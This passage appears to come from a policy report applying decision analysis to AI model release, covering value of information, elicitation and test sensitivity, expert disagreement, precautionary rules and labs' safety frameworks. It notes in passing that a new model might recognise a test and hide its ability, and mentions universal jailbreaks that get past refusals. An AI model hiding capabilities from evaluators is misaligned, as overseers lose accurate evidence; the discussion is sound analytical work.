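- There is an 8% chance that the company restricts a dangerous model and some harm gets through anyway, which adds 16.

The total is 73, compared with 120 for restricting without the test. The difference of 47 is the *value of information*, the amount by which the test lowers the expected loss of the decision that follows it. The company should pay up to 47 for the test, including the cost of any delay. At a cost of 10 a week for holding the model back completely, the test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about four and a half weeks.

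The standard source for this idea is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard starts with an imaginary clairvoyant who always gives the right answer. No real test can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so the value of that answer is the upper limit on what to spend on a test. In the AI example, the clairvoyant would save the company the cost of 100 in the 90% of cases where the restriction is unnecessary. The answer is therefore worth 90 on average, and no test of this model for this decision could be worth more.

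Howard also shows that even perfect information may be worth very little. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' bids. Learning its costs exactly would raise its expected profit by less than 4%. The value of finding something out depends on how much the answer would improve the decision, which people easily overlook when they are very uncertain.

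### Why elicitation decides a test's worth

Now suppose the testers are less skilled at elicitation and detect the capability only half the time (a sensitivity of 50%). After a negative result, the probability that the model is dangerous is 5.8%, just above the cut-off of 5.6%. The company should therefore restrict the model whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

The test still provides information, because a negative result lowers the probability from 10% to 5.8%. But if a company released because of that drop, its expected loss would be 124, which is worse than restricting without any test. A company could easily make this mistake because the drop is so large.

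| Sensitivity | Probability of danger after a negative result | Best response to a negative result | Value of the test ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% | Restrict | 0 |
| 60% | 4.7% | Release | 13 |
| 80% | 2.4% | Release | 47 |
| 90% | 1.2% | Release | 64 |
| 100% | 0% | Release | 81 |

Once the test is good enough to change the decision, each extra ten percentage points of sensitivity adds 17 to its value. With 80% sensitivity, lowering the specificity from 90% to 60% would cut the test's value from 47 to 20, because false positives would lead the company to restrict many more harmless models.

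Better elicitation can be cheap by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) tested models on hacking tasks with unusually large computing budgets. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. A reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeated attempts, but even 10,000 attempts at the highest price would cost less than $600,000.

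Tests with a low token budget are most likely to miss the capabilities that matter most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so a budget that was large enough to test last year's model may be too small for a newer one.

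Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They assume that a test can miss a danger but never detect one that isn't there, so the worst danger detected is a lower limit on the real one. If evaluators have few tests for the more severe dangers, their estimate falls further below the real danger as AI models improve, and they notice late that a model has crossed a threshold. Real tests can also produce false positives, for instance when an AI model has seen the answers in training, so in practice the worst danger detected may be greater than the real one.

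Companies need to know a test's sensitivity before they can calculate its value. Kaur recommends using a *positive control*, a model that testers know has the capability. If they test this model repeatedly and detect the capability 80% of the time, they can estimate the sensitivity at 80%. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that nobody can properly weigh a negative result without it. The true sensitivity may still be lower than the estimate, because a new model might recognise the test and hide its ability when the control did not.

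### When to stop testing

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision and the improvement outweighs the test's drawbacks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this rule to medicine by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should test only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold they should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one they should treat without testing.

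The formulas in Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* give limits of 0.7% and 21% for the 80% test in the example. These limits assume that testing causes no loss. If it causes a loss of 20, including from delay, the range narrows to 2.2% to 16%.

The company's 10% estimate is inside both ranges, so the company should run the test. If the result is positive, the probability rises to 47% and the company should stop. If a second test of the same quality then came back negative, the probability would still be 16%, well above the cut-off for restriction.

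If the first result is negative, the probability falls to 2.4%. A second test is then worth up to 23, because it might catch a danger that the first one missed. After two negative results, the probability is about 0.5%, and the company should stop testing and release the model. A third test could not change the decision, because even a positive result would raise the probability to only 4.2%.

This assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If the same team uses the same methods, it will probably miss the same things, and the second negative result will add very little. Kaur similarly argues that a red-teaming expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. For an independent repeat, someone has to start from the beginning.

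Considering tests one at a time can also lead a company to stop testing too early. A single test with 50% sensitivity was worth nothing in the example. But if two such independent tests are both negative, the probability falls to 3.3%, and the company can release the model. Together the two tests are worth 30. Howard similarly found that removing two uncertainties at once can be worth more than the combined value of removing each separately. Before rejecting a weak test, the company should check whether it would be useful combined with others.

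The 2025 laboratory trial is an example of how far evidence changes people's risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 65 forecasters to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the trial's result. After learning it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would raise the median to 0.7%.

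Suppose a government relied on these forecasts and would act on any risk above 0.1%. It would act after either result, so the trial would have no value for that decision. If its threshold were 0.5%, the result could change whether it acted. The same trial can therefore be worth a lot to one decision-maker and nothing to another, even though both learn the same facts.

### Restricting or releasing during the test

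The company also has to decide whether to restrict the model while the test is running. Suppose the 80% test takes a month, and the harm and the loss from restriction in the worked example are both spread evenly over a year. Restricting the model for that month has an expected loss of 10, while ordinary release has an expected loss of about 17.

If the company restricts the model during the test and then acts on the result, its expected loss for the year is 77. If it releases the model during the test, the expected loss is 84. Both are better than restricting the model for the whole year without testing, which has an expected loss of 120.

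The gap of 7 probably understates the advantage of restricting, because harm may not be spread evenly over the year. Criminals who had the model for a month could collect software flaws and exploit them later in the year. A company can lift a restriction as soon as a negative result arrives, but it can't take back what attackers have already learned.

The difference is greatest when an ordinary release means publishing the model's weights. Once people have copies, a positive test result comes too late to restrict anything, so the expected loss is 200 however accurate the test is.

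A temporary restriction can therefore make sense even when a permanent one would not. Suppose the probability of danger is 4%, below the cut-off. With no further test available, the company should publish the weights, because the expected loss is 80 if it publishes and 108 if it restricts them. But if the company holds the weights back until it has run the 80% test, the expected loss falls to 35. It should wait as long as the test and the delay together add less than 45 to that loss.

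### When the harm or the effect of the restriction is uncertain

Nobody knows *H* precisely, but the rule depends only on its average. If the harm in the worked example were equally likely to be 200 or 3,800, the average would still be 2,000 and the decision would be the same.

The average harm can be very different from the most likely harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a harm of 500 and a 10% chance of a harm of 15,500. The average is again 2,000, and the company should restrict the model. A committee that used the most likely figure of 500 would calculate a cut-off of 22% and release the model. This mistake is easy to make with epidemics and large cyberattacks, where a few extreme cases account for most of the expected harm.

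Published estimates for biology suggest the range. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which GovAI values at about $100 billion. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities.

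The increases in probability are similar, at 0.85 and 1.2 percentage points, but GovAI's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people instead, the experts' forecast would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year, a loss of about $10 billion at GovAI's value per death. The two calculations of *H* therefore differ tenfold, mainly because they assume epidemics of different sizes.

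Whether this matters depends on the cost of the restriction. Suppose a restriction prevents 90% of the harm.

| Annual cost of the restriction | Cut-off if the harm is $100 billion a year | Cut-off if the harm is $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| $1 billion | 1.1% | 11% |

A company that thought there was a 5% chance of the capability should adopt the cheaper restriction under either estimate. Whether it should adopt the more expensive one depends on which estimate it believes. GovAI's reviewers reached similar medians but were all highly uncertain. Both estimates also describe the effect of AI in general. If similar models are already available, one more release adds less harm, so its *H* is lower.

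Uncertainty about *r* works in much the same way. In the worked example, restriction is better if it prevents more than half the harm. If the company's estimates of *r* run from 70% to 95%, it doesn't need a more precise figure. If they run from 20% to 95%, testing the safeguards may be more useful than testing the capability again.

Averaging *H* and *r* separately can give the wrong answer, because restrictions may work worst against the most dangerous attackers. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 500, from amateurs whom the restriction stops 90% of the time, or 3,500, from professionals whom it stops 20% of the time. Multiplying the average harm by the average share prevented gives 1,100 of harm prevented, but the correct average is 575. At a probability of 10%, using 1,100 would lead to restriction when release is the better choice. A stronger restriction that also stopped professionals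 might still be worthwhile.

Some rules deal with uncertainty by adding a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers should allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to a model and safeguards that people get around under the EU's Code of Practice, but they often leave this margin out. In the expected-loss calculation, weak elicitation raises the probability that remains after a negative result, and unreliable safeguards lower *r*. A company that makes both adjustments and then adds a margin for the same reasons counts the same problems twice, while one that makes neither adjustment will release models that it should restrict.

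## What to do when experts cannot agree on a probability

In the worked example, the company thought there was a 10% chance that its model was dangerous, and restricting the model was worthwhile if that chance was above 5.6%. If some of its experts had said 1% and others 30%, release would have been the better choice on the first estimate and restriction on the second. The company would have had to decide which estimate to use, or find a rule that doesn't require choosing one.

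### Why there may be no agreed figure

Car insurers can estimate a driver's chance of crashing because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. The share of those drivers who crash is the *base rate*. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that human extinction caused by AI has no base rate, because nothing like it has happened. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI.

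Whether a particular model can exploit software flaws is a much easier question, since testers can run the model hundreds of times. The missing base rate matters more for the harm, *H*, which depends, for example, on how many people would use a capable model to try to start an epidemic and how far they would get.

A company cannot settle a disagreement about the probability of a rare disaster by trusting the experts with the best track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. An observer would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which forecaster is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

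Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 experts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Experts assessing a new model often rely on the same developer's tests, and if those tests used weak elicitation, they will all underestimate the danger.

Experts may also have different attacks in mind. One biologist might picture a novice who would fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help, while another pictures a trained microbiologist who needs help with a single step. They could agree about every test result and still give very different probabilities of harm.

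Discussion doesn't always bring experts who disagree closer together. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants could earn money by persuading each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. New data may help more than discussion, since forecasters moved closer together after the 2025 laboratory trial.

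### Averaging the estimates or keeping the range

When experts disagree about a probability, a company's decision can depend on how it averages their estimates, a choice that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose four of a company's five experts put the probability of danger at 1% and the fifth puts it at 30%. The ordinary average is 6.8%, so the company should restrict the model. The median is 1% and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five figures multiplied together) is about 2%, and on either of those figures the company should release it.

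If the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected-loss rule calls for the ordinary average of their estimates. Bates objects in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and one high estimate can indeed pull the average far above what most experts believe. But that estimate should count in a decision, for the same reason that the company should use the average harm rather than the most likely harm.

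The problem is harder if the company has no idea how likely each expert is to be right. The fifth expert could be the only one who understands the attack, or could be wrong. In that case it may be better to keep the whole range of estimates. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side definitely has a star, and at most 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have one too. A single estimate of 1/3 is reasonable, but it hides how much you don't know. CSET calls the lower figure *belief* and the upper one *plausibility*.

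The company can compare its range with the cut-off of 5.6%. If every estimate is on the same side, it needn't settle the disagreement and should restrict the model if they are above the cut-off or release it if they are below. A range of 1% to 30% includes the cut-off, so the disagreement affects the decision, and the company should find out why the fifth expert is so worried. Mistakenly restricting the model would add $82 million to the expected loss if 1% is right, while mistakenly releasing it would add $440 million if 30% is right.

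### Rules that need no probability

If the experts still disagree when the company has to act, it needs another rule. Philosophers and policymakers have proposed several:

- *Maximin*: choose the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.
- *Minimax regret*: choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the loss from an action minus the lowest loss that any available action would have caused in the same circumstances.
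- *The weak precautionary principle*: where harm may be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective precautions.
- *The strong precautionary principle*: if you cannot rule out serious harm, take serious measures to prevent it.

The weak principle follows the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. The strong one follows a summary by the philosopher Lara Buchak in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further than Rio. It calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

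Maximin and minimax regret both lead to restriction in the worked example, but they can lead to different choices when a restriction is expensive. Suppose the company's only effective restriction is to withhold the model from nearly everyone, which would cost $1.2 billion. As before, the harm would be $2 billion and the restriction would prevent 90% of it. The table gives the losses in millions of dollars.

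| Action | Loss if the model lacks the capability | Loss if it has the capability | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Restriction | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 |

Under maximin, the company restricts the model, because its worst-case loss is 1,400 if it restricts and 2,000 if it releases. Under minimax regret, it releases the model, because releasing a dangerous model would lose 600 more than restricting it, while restricting a harmless model would lose 1,200 more than releasing it.

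Neither rule uses a probability, but in this table each gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule would at a particular probability. Maximin matches a probability of 100%, because the company looks only at the column where the model is dangerous. Minimax regret matches 50%. The cut-off for this restriction is 67%, which is between the two, so the rules disagree.

Maximin can be extremely cautious. If the restriction cost 1,790, the worst loss would be 1,990, and a company following maximin would still choose it to improve its worst case by 10. Minimax regret avoids this, but it treats the capability as if it had a 50% chance, which is hard to justify when every expert puts the chance at 30% or less.

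Maximin can also favour the less cautious option. Suppose a restriction costs 100 but might fail completely. Its worst loss is then 2,100, compared with 2,000 for ordinary release, so a company following maximin would release the model. Under minimax regret it would restrict the model, since the most it could regret is the wasted 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake or make no difference, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, because a dead lake with contaminated water is the worst outcome, while someone following minimax regret would add the chemical. Hansson thinks maximin is the right reading of precaution, but other writers prefer minimax regret, so calling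 a decision "precautionary" doesn't settle which rule to use.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The best-known criticism of the strong precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the principle gives no guidance at all, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. Sunstein concludes that the principle is "literally paralyzing" if applied consistently.

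For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws could help criminals attack hospitals, so the strong principle forbids release. Restricting it could leave hospitals with flaws that their security staff would have found with it, and criminals with other tools might exploit those flaws. Nobody can rule that out either, so the principle also forbids restriction. Further testing leaves hospitals without the model's help in the meantime.

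Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. An attack carried out with a new AI model would be front-page news, but if an attack succeeded because a restriction kept a hospital from getting the model, the restriction might not even be recorded as a cause in the statistics.

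Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster. The objection also has little force against the weak principle, which only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Critics say that the weak principle is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined criticism that the principle is either trivial or incoherent (*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*).

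Steel points out that requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies doesn't solve the problem, because there may be just as much evidence that the precaution would do harm. In the hospital example, the evidence that AI models help defenders comes largely from the same tests as the evidence that they could help attackers.

### Two replies

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, limits the principle to a few cases. Gardiner takes three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and would use maximin only when all of them hold:

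- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about the gains they would give up.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.

Later versions of the principle add that the threat must be realistic, and Hopster finds that all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this condition. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the three conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production, which is small compared with a possible catastrophe.

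A filter that blocks detailed questions about making a pandemic virus might also meet the conditions, if few people have a legitimate need for the answers. A broad limit on a model's hacking skills probably wouldn't, because defenders care a great deal about what they would lose. The precaution must also work, and a restriction wouldn't prevent the unacceptable outcome if criminals could get equally good help from another model.

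Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions cover only the easy cases. When a cheap precaution reliably prevents a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule favours it. The earlier figures support this objection, since a restriction that costs 100 and prevents 1,800 of harm is the right choice under both maximin and minimax regret. Real disputes are mostly about expensive or unreliable precautions, and Gardiner's conditions don't help with those. The conditions can still help people see what they disagree about. As Gardiner notes, critics of the precautionary principle are often really arguing that its conditions don't hold in a particular case.

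Steel's solution is to require that precautions be *proportionate*, which involves two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

Suppose a company adopts the rule "if there is scientific evidence that an action could contribute to a major cyberattack, don't take it". The rule counts against releasing the hacking model to everyone, but also against withholding it from everyone, because there is evidence that defenders need it. A total ban therefore fails the consistency test. Giving the model to vetted defenders might pass, if there is no good evidence that this would contribute to an attack. If two vetting schemes pass, the company should choose the cheaper one.

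This answers Sunstein's objection as long as at least one option passes. It also makes the company judge a precaution by the same standard as the danger. But the answer depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covered any possible contribution to an attack, even vetted access would fail, because a vetted customer could leak the model's findings. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the experts may disagree about that too.

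*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) raises a more technical problem. One formal version of the principle ranks actions by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, and treats two actions as equally acceptable if that likelihood is the same. If two release plans have the same chance of catastrophe but one is less likely to cause a smaller, still costly breach, that plan is clearly better, yet this version allows either. A supporter could break the tie by looking at the other outcomes, but Stewart also proves a conflict for a second version that doesn't treat ties this way. The proofs don't require exact probabilities, so they still apply in the cases the principle is meant for, where none are available.

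Buchak's rule keeps probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight. In one version, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the disaster gets the remaining 19%. In the original worked example, this lowers the cut-off for restriction from 5.6% to about 2.8%. Unlike maximin, the rule still takes the downsides of restriction into account. It suits a company that has a probability but is especially worried about the worst case. A company whose estimates run from 1% to 30% would still have to choose one.

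### Whether governments should use such estimates at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe these estimates as guesses that look like measurements. Their objection is partly political. A government that limits what people can do should be able to justify the limit to the people it burdens, and it can't do that with a number that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

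*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends policies that would be useful whether the danger is large or small. Most of these increase *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and schools. These measures would also help against attackers who never use AI. The essay argues that restrictions on leading models give society a few months at most, because openly available models catch up. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

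The case for resilience is strong, and a government can accept it without accepting everything the two say about probabilities. But a company can't use it to decide what to do with a particular model next week. Better DNA screening could take years to set up, and in the meantime the company has to release the model or hold it back.

Refusing to estimate a probability doesn't avoid that choice. If a company accepts the original worked example's figures for harm and cost, releasing the model means acting as if the chance of danger were below 5.6%, and restricting it means acting as if the chance were higher. Stating the number at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that explicit forecasts also make people accountable, because others can check who predicts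 AI progress well. That works for questions that will be answered in the next year or two, such as test scores, where Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting, but it doesn't work for extinction.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader agrees that policies should do more good than harm if the danger is negligible, but wants them to do so if the danger is high as well. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is reasonable in a liberal democracy, but it is a view about which error is worse, and it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

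### Keeping options open

A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. The advantage of being able to choose later is called *option value*, and it can justify waiting even when experts cannot agree on a probability.

Suppose the company in the original worked example is considering publishing the weights, and another month of study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now could lead to a regret of 1,700, and restricting the model permanently could lead to a regret of 100. If the company waits a month and then acts on the answer, its regret is at most about 8, the loss from restricting the model for that month.

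*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments, which may one day want to restrain AI development. It lists the changes that could make this impossible. The paper rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, the spread of untracked AI chips as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Barnett recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, since these steps cost relatively little and don't commit anyone to a halt.

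Doing nothing can also close off options. In Gardiner's example from climate policy, the United States promised in 1992 to stabilise its emissions, then kept investing in equipment that made its later target much harder to meet. Barnett similarly expects restraint to become harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI.

The argument for waiting is much weaker if the month's study could miss the danger, because the company might still publish a dangerous model. The largest regret from waiting then rises to more than 1,500, and minimax regret favours permanent restriction instead. To show that the study is worth waiting for, the company needs to know roughly how often the study would miss the danger, so it still needs a probability. If the company plans no further study, waiting only adds to the losses.

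Waiting is also less useful if rivals will soon publish something similar. The company may gain a few months, but they help little unless software makers use them to repair flaws.

A restriction is also not always easy to undo. If a hospital suffers an attack that the model would have helped it prevent, lifting the restriction afterwards won't help its patients. Government powers can outlast the reason for them, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that controls on AI models could become a permanent expansion of state power over what people build and publish. In their examples, the US government eventually lifted its restrictions on encryption software, but the surveillance powers that grew after terrorists began using dynamite kept expanding.

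The argument can also justify waiting forever. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But if so, the same reason to wait will still apply next month. A company or government that restricts a model to keep its options open should therefore decide at the start what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction and when it will review that evidence.

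## How company rules turn doubt into action

Many AI developers have written policies that set out what they will do if a model might be dangerous. Such a policy has to settle who bears the *burden of proof*, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a defendant goes free if the jury is in doubt. A drug company bears it when it wants to sell a new medicine, so a medicine with inconclusive trials stays off the market. Specialists often can't prove that an AI model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one, so the burden of proof often determines what the developer does.

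### Three triggers and how companies can game them

A policy can use any of three triggers, or a mixture of them:

- Under a *proof rule*, stronger safeguards apply once someone has shown that the model has the capability.
- Under a *rule-out standard*, stronger safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold.
- Under an *early-warning rule*, the company acts when a test result reaches an alert level set below the threshold.

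The choice of rule can matter more than the test results. In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and restricting it was worthwhile above 5.6%. Suppose a company with a proof rule requires 90% certainty that a model is dangerous before restricting it. A positive result on the 80% test raises the probability to 47%, and a second, independent positive raises it to 88%. The company would still release the model, even though restricting it was the better choice before any testing.

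Suppose a company with a rule-out standard wants to be 99% sure that the model is safe. After one negative result, the probability of danger is still 2.4%, so the company would restrict a model it ought to release, until a second negative result brought that probability below 1%.

A company that acts only on proof of danger is therefore more likely to miss real dangers, while one that acts unless danger has been ruled out is more likely to raise false alarms. How much more likely depends on how sure the company has to be, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a number on that in its policy.

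If a rule requires a company to act only once danger is proven, the company can game it by putting little effort into elicitation. Its testers will then find little, and it may release the model. It can also respond to each alarming result by asking for another study while the model stays on sale.

Under a rule-out standard, weak testing should work against a company, because it has to restrict the model if it lacks good evidence. But the company decides when the evidence is good enough. In the same example, a test that misses half of all dangerous models leaves a 5.8% chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result, and a committee eager to release could accept that result as proof of safety. The company could also redefine the threshold so that its models stay below it, or weaken the safeguards that the threshold requires. If the safeguards are cheap, some companies may instead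 be tempted to overuse the standard, since "we can't rule it out" makes a product sound powerful.

An early-warning rule will produce many false alarms if the company sets the alert far below the threshold, but the warning may come too late if the alert is just below it. For example, if scores rise by ten points between two rounds of testing, a model could pass both the threshold and an alert set five points below it in that interval. A company can most easily game this rule by attaching a weak response to the alert, such as a promise to test more often.

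### The triggers in three companies' policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and called for a sixfold safety buffer, to give warning while models were still well short of the threshold. The buffer proved hard to use. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques.

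In October 2024 Anthropic switched to a rule-out standard. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Under this standard, staff had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold, or the stronger safeguards applied.

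OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

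To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, scores that suggest the model may have reached the level. An internal advisory group then reviews the results and any other evidence. It can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment". The framework has no default if the deeper study is also inconclusive, so the group can decide either way.

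The duty applies to models that "reach" a threshold, so the wording is closest to a proof rule. OpenAI will also start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but this early warning doesn't hold up a release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, prefers this version to the previous one but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. This criticism is fair, because a strict rule about when to act gives little protection if almost any action will satisfy it.

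OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes the threshold harder to game. If the baseline were whatever was on the market, every developer could point to its rivals' products and conclude that its own model added nothing.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, which had reached version 3.1 by 2026, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets an "alert threshold" below each one to warn that a model is getting close. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, while keeping the model on sale. That was a sensible use of a warning, but it also shows how much depends on the company's response.

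| Policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A result on a test chosen in advance, with a buffer below the threshold | The company relies on the buffer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Failure to show that the model is far enough below the threshold | The safeguards apply |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | A finding that the model has reached the threshold | The advisory group uses its judgment |
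| Google DeepMind | An alert set below the threshold | The company prepares for the threshold |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and kept the framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still used the framework's Critical level when it classified Astra on 1 September.

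### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's rule-out standard first led to stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had run under baseline safeguards called AI Safety Level 2. The policy required the stricter Level 3 for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required Level 3 for models if, in Anthropic's words, "we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" that threshold.

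Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for Level 2 protections to be sufficient, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model at Level 3 even if it hadn't yet established that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

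Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Experts who tried to misuse it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold.

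Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, which it described in the models' system card. Small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet group an average of 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 an average of 42% and the group with Opus 4 an average of 63%. The uplift was therefore about 1.7-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.5-fold for Opus 4.

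These figures are very uncertain. Anthropic gave each group's average a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. At one extreme, the uplift would be 1.3-fold (50% for the Opus group against 38% for the internet group). At the other, it would be more than sixfold (76% against 12%). The trial also tested only planning, not laboratory work.

A rule that required proof of danger would probably not have triggered Level 3 safeguards on this evidence. The rule-out standard required them unless Anthropic could show that the model was well below the threshold, and it couldn't. Anthropic explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. It was confident enough to rule out the need for Level 4, the next set of safeguards.

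The most important new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Their main purpose was to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's refusals and let an attacker extract help over a long project. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent.

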